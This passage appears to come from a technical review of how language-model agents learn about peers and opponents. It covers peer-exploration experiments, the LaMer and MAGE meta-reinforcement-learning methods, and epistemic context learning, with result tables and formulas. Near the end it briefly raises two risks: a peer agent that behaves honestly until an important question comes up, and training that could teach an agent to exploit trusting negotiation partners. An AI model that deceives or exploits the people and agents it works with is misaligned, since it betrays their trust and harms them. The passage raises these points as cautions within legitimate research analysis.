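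Gemini-2.5-Flash gained at most 16 points, and it did not gain significantly when two of the honest parties were demanding. A model that can judge its partners may therefore still need to learn how to act on that judgement.

### Testing what other agents can do

The negotiators could watch everyone's votes, but an agent often learns about a peer only by working with it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 50 arithmetic questions to pass, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent could see how often it had chosen each peer and how often that peer had been right.

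Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did this 30 times. They tended to settle on one peer within the first few questions and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. Their failure to keep checking which peer was better is a more serious problem than the wrong choices themselves. In this task, always choosing the worse peer loses only five correct answers in 50 on average, and the better peer was hard to identify. Even after 25 questions to each, the worse peer would be ahead about a fifth of the time.

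The same thing happened in a group of four different models that worked on science questions, where GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 choices. Telling agents to explore did not reliably fix this. When ten agents held different documents, those told to explore did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

An explicit selection rule worked better. Choi and colleagues had a program estimate how much each peer would help, add a bonus for uncertainty and choose the peer with the highest total:

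$$\text{score}_a = \hat{r}_a + \alpha\,u_a$$

Here $\hat{r}_a$ is the estimated benefit of asking peer $a$, $u_a$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A peer that the agent has rarely consulted gets a large bonus, so the program tries it occasionally. Because the program chooses which peer to ask, the model does not learn to explore.

### LaMer: credit for what an attempt makes possible

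Reinforcement learning can teach a model to explore if an episode includes the later interactions that benefit from the exploration. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced LaMer, which does this for a single agent with no partners. This kind of training is called *meta-reinforcement learning*, because the agent learns how to learn from its own experience.

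The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting point. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The next attempt's context includes the earlier attempts and reflections. Training stops the series when an attempt succeeds. For an action on step $t$ of attempt $n$, the credit before subtracting a baseline is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

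where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward from a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts, counted from 0. The discount $\gamma$ is normally 0.6. The training objective is the expected value of $G_0^{(0)}$, the discounted reward from the whole series. A reflection earns credit from the attempt that follows it.

For example, suppose an agent has two attempts to fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, and success is worth 1. It can guess the cause, which works 40% of the time on either attempt. Or it can spend most of the first attempt running checks. It then has only a 10% chance of fixing the fault on that attempt but a 90% chance on the second. The expected rewards are

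$$\text{Guess first:}\quad 0.4 + 0.6 \times (0.6 \times 0.4) \approx 0.54$$

$$\text{Check first:}\quad 0.1 + 0.6 \times (0.9 \times 0.9) \approx 0.59$$

In each line, the first 0.6 is the discount $\gamma$, and the brackets contain the probability of failing on the first attempt and succeeding on the second. Training on single attempts favours guessing (0.4, compared with 0.1 for checking). Training on both attempts favours checking if $\gamma$ is above about 0.53. Checking first gives the agent a 91% chance of fixing the fault within two attempts, compared with 64% for guessing.

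Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, the puzzle game Minesweeper and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that they trained on separate attempts. The table shows how often each model succeeded within one, two or three attempts:

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
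| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect if it had learned to explore. LaMer is therefore a poor choice if the agent gets only one attempt.

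The agent did best on all three tasks when its context held only the short reflections, without the full record of earlier attempts. In Minesweeper, it succeeded on 80.5% of tasks within three attempts with the reflections alone, 74.4% with both the reflections and the record, and 69.5% with the record alone.

The ability to learn from earlier attempts can transfer to unfamiliar tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on five games, with three attempts at each task, and tested it on two others. In one, Mastermind, where the player works out a hidden sequence, the model succeeded on 59% of third attempts. A model trained on single attempts at the same five games succeeded on 21%, below the untrained model's 27%. In the other, a maze, the model trained with three attempts reached 55% and the model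 trained on single attempts reached 45%.

### MAGE: adapting to an opponent

In LaMer, what stays the same across attempts is the task. *MAGE* applies the idea to games, where the thing to learn about is the opponent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker as follows:

1. The training program picks an opponent from a pool of fixed strategies without telling the agent which one. The Tic-Tac-Toe pool contains a search program, players with favourite patterns and players that move at random. The poker opponents range from cautious to aggressive.
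2. The agent plays three games against that opponent and writes a reflection after each. It can read its earlier reflections in the later games.
3. Each game's reward is its improvement on the previous one, $R_n - R_{n-1}$, with $R_0$ set to 0.

Added up over three games, the rewards equal the result of the last game:

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, two losses followed by a win give rewards of −1, 0 and +2, which add up to +1. The agent can therefore use the early games to learn how the opponent plays. But training discounts the rewards from later games, so the early results still have some influence.

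The table shows success rates at the end of the series, with the search program as the Tic-Tac-Toe opponent:

| Method | Tic-Tac-Toe | Kuhn Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reflections | 24.2% | 64.8% |
| Trained on separate games (GiGPO) | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| LaMer | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% |

The Tic-Tac-Toe result supports training on a series, although LaMer achieves most of the same gain over training on separate games. The Kuhn Poker result is weak evidence because the untrained model already scored almost as high as MAGE. Yang and colleagues describe 65.6% as the theoretical maximum. They also count a series as successful once the model has succeeded at least once, so some of the improvement over a series would occur even without learning.

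MAGE assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed throughout the series, so what the agent learns in the first game still holds in the third. If the opponent is also learning, that assumption fails, and the agent may prepare for a habit the opponent has already dropped. Unlike opponent shaping, MAGE gives the agent no practice at influencing what another learner does next. Yang and colleagues leave opponents that evolve with the agent to future work.

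### Learning to judge peers by their record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) train an agent to decide which of its peers to believe. They first tested whether an ordinary reward for correct answers would teach this. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a question, two peers' answers with reasoning, and a record of both peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. After GRPO training, the model answered 86.5% of the maths questions correctly.

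The model had hardly learned to use the peers' past record. When the researchers made the previously reliable peer wrong and the other one right, accuracy fell only to 81.1%, and on programming questions it rose slightly. The model mostly judged the current answers, which worked well enough to earn the reward.

The new method separates the two decisions:

1. The model reads only the record, writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one. It earns a reward of 1 for naming the right peer.
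2. The model then reads the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record itself. It earns a reward for a correct final answer.

This raised accuracy on the maths questions from 86.5% to 100%. When the peers gave answers without reasoning, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1%. The separation matters because without it, the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. When the researchers added the reward for naming the reliable peer but let the model see everything at once, accuracy fell to 62.2% when the peers gave only answers.

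In a harder test, one peer gave correct answers and three defended wrong ones. Qwen3-4B trained with the new method answered 90.0% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 78.9% when trained without the record. On difficult science questions, the scores were 70.0% and 62.5%, but that test had only 40 questions, so the difference is three answers. Zhou and colleagues also tested larger models, but only by prompting them to follow the two steps.

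In this training, the researchers give the agent a record of its peers' past behavior and reward it for one new question at a time. The agent therefore learns to read a peer's history, but not to test a peer now so that it can choose better later. It could also trust a good record too much. When the researchers reversed the peers' reliability, the accuracy of a prompted Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. A peer could exploit that trust by being honest until an important question came up.

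### Longer runs

The attempts in a series must run one after another, so training takes longer even with the same total number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues compared 24 separate attempts per task with eight LaMer series of up to three attempts each, and LaMer took about twice as long to train.

The history also takes up context. If each interaction adds 3,000 tokens, an agent starts the tenth with 27,000 tokens of history. Lin and colleagues limited their series to three attempts because their model's context could hold only about 32,000 tokens. Series that exceeded this limit received no reward, which could discourage long but useful exploration. Short reflections save space, but an agent may leave out a detail that matters later.

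Training may not need to cover the full length of a deployment. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that training on six successive encounters curbed a drift in how agents review each other's work, and that the effect held for four further encounters.

### Weaker credit signals

Credit assignment is especially crude in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, who gave every token in a series the same advantage, based on the number of successful attempts. A series that goes failure, success, success gets the same advantage as one that goes success, success, failure, because both have two successes, although only the first looks like learning.

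LaMer's rule is more precise because it ignores rewards received before an action, but like MAPoRL's, it credits an early action with every later success. Grouping attempts into series also provides fewer independent comparisons for the same amount of text, since 24 separate attempts become eight series.

MAGE's reward for improvement distinguishes between the two series in the example. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the undiscounted rewards add up to 1 for the first series and 0 for the second. In an ablation on WebShop, this reward led to a success rate of 100%, while adding up the results, as LaMer does, produced almost no improvement from one attempt to the next. But the comparison may depend on the setup, since LaMer scored 70.3% on WebShop in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 89.1% in its own paper.

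### Choosing the partners

When the partners vary, a good result may only mean that the partner was easy to beat. MAGE therefore compares each series only with other series played against the same kind of opponent. Without this restriction, its success rate in Tic-Tac-Toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%. Training against a pool with fewer search programs and more simple players also lowered the rate, to 57.8%.

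Training against a single opponent avoids this problem but teaches a narrower skill. A model trained this way did slightly better than MAGE against that opponent, but it needed more games than MAGE to reach the same result against a stronger search program.

The partners also determine what kind of adaptation earns a reward. MAGE rewards an agent for finding an opponent's weaknesses, which makes sense in Tic-Tac-Toe. In a negotiation, the same training could teach the agent to take advantage of a trusting partner, especially if the partners in training never retaliate. Partners that never change would also give the agent no practice at noticing when a record is out of date. To teach that, a developer would have to include partners that change partway through a series, with enough interactions afterward for the agent to notice and respond.
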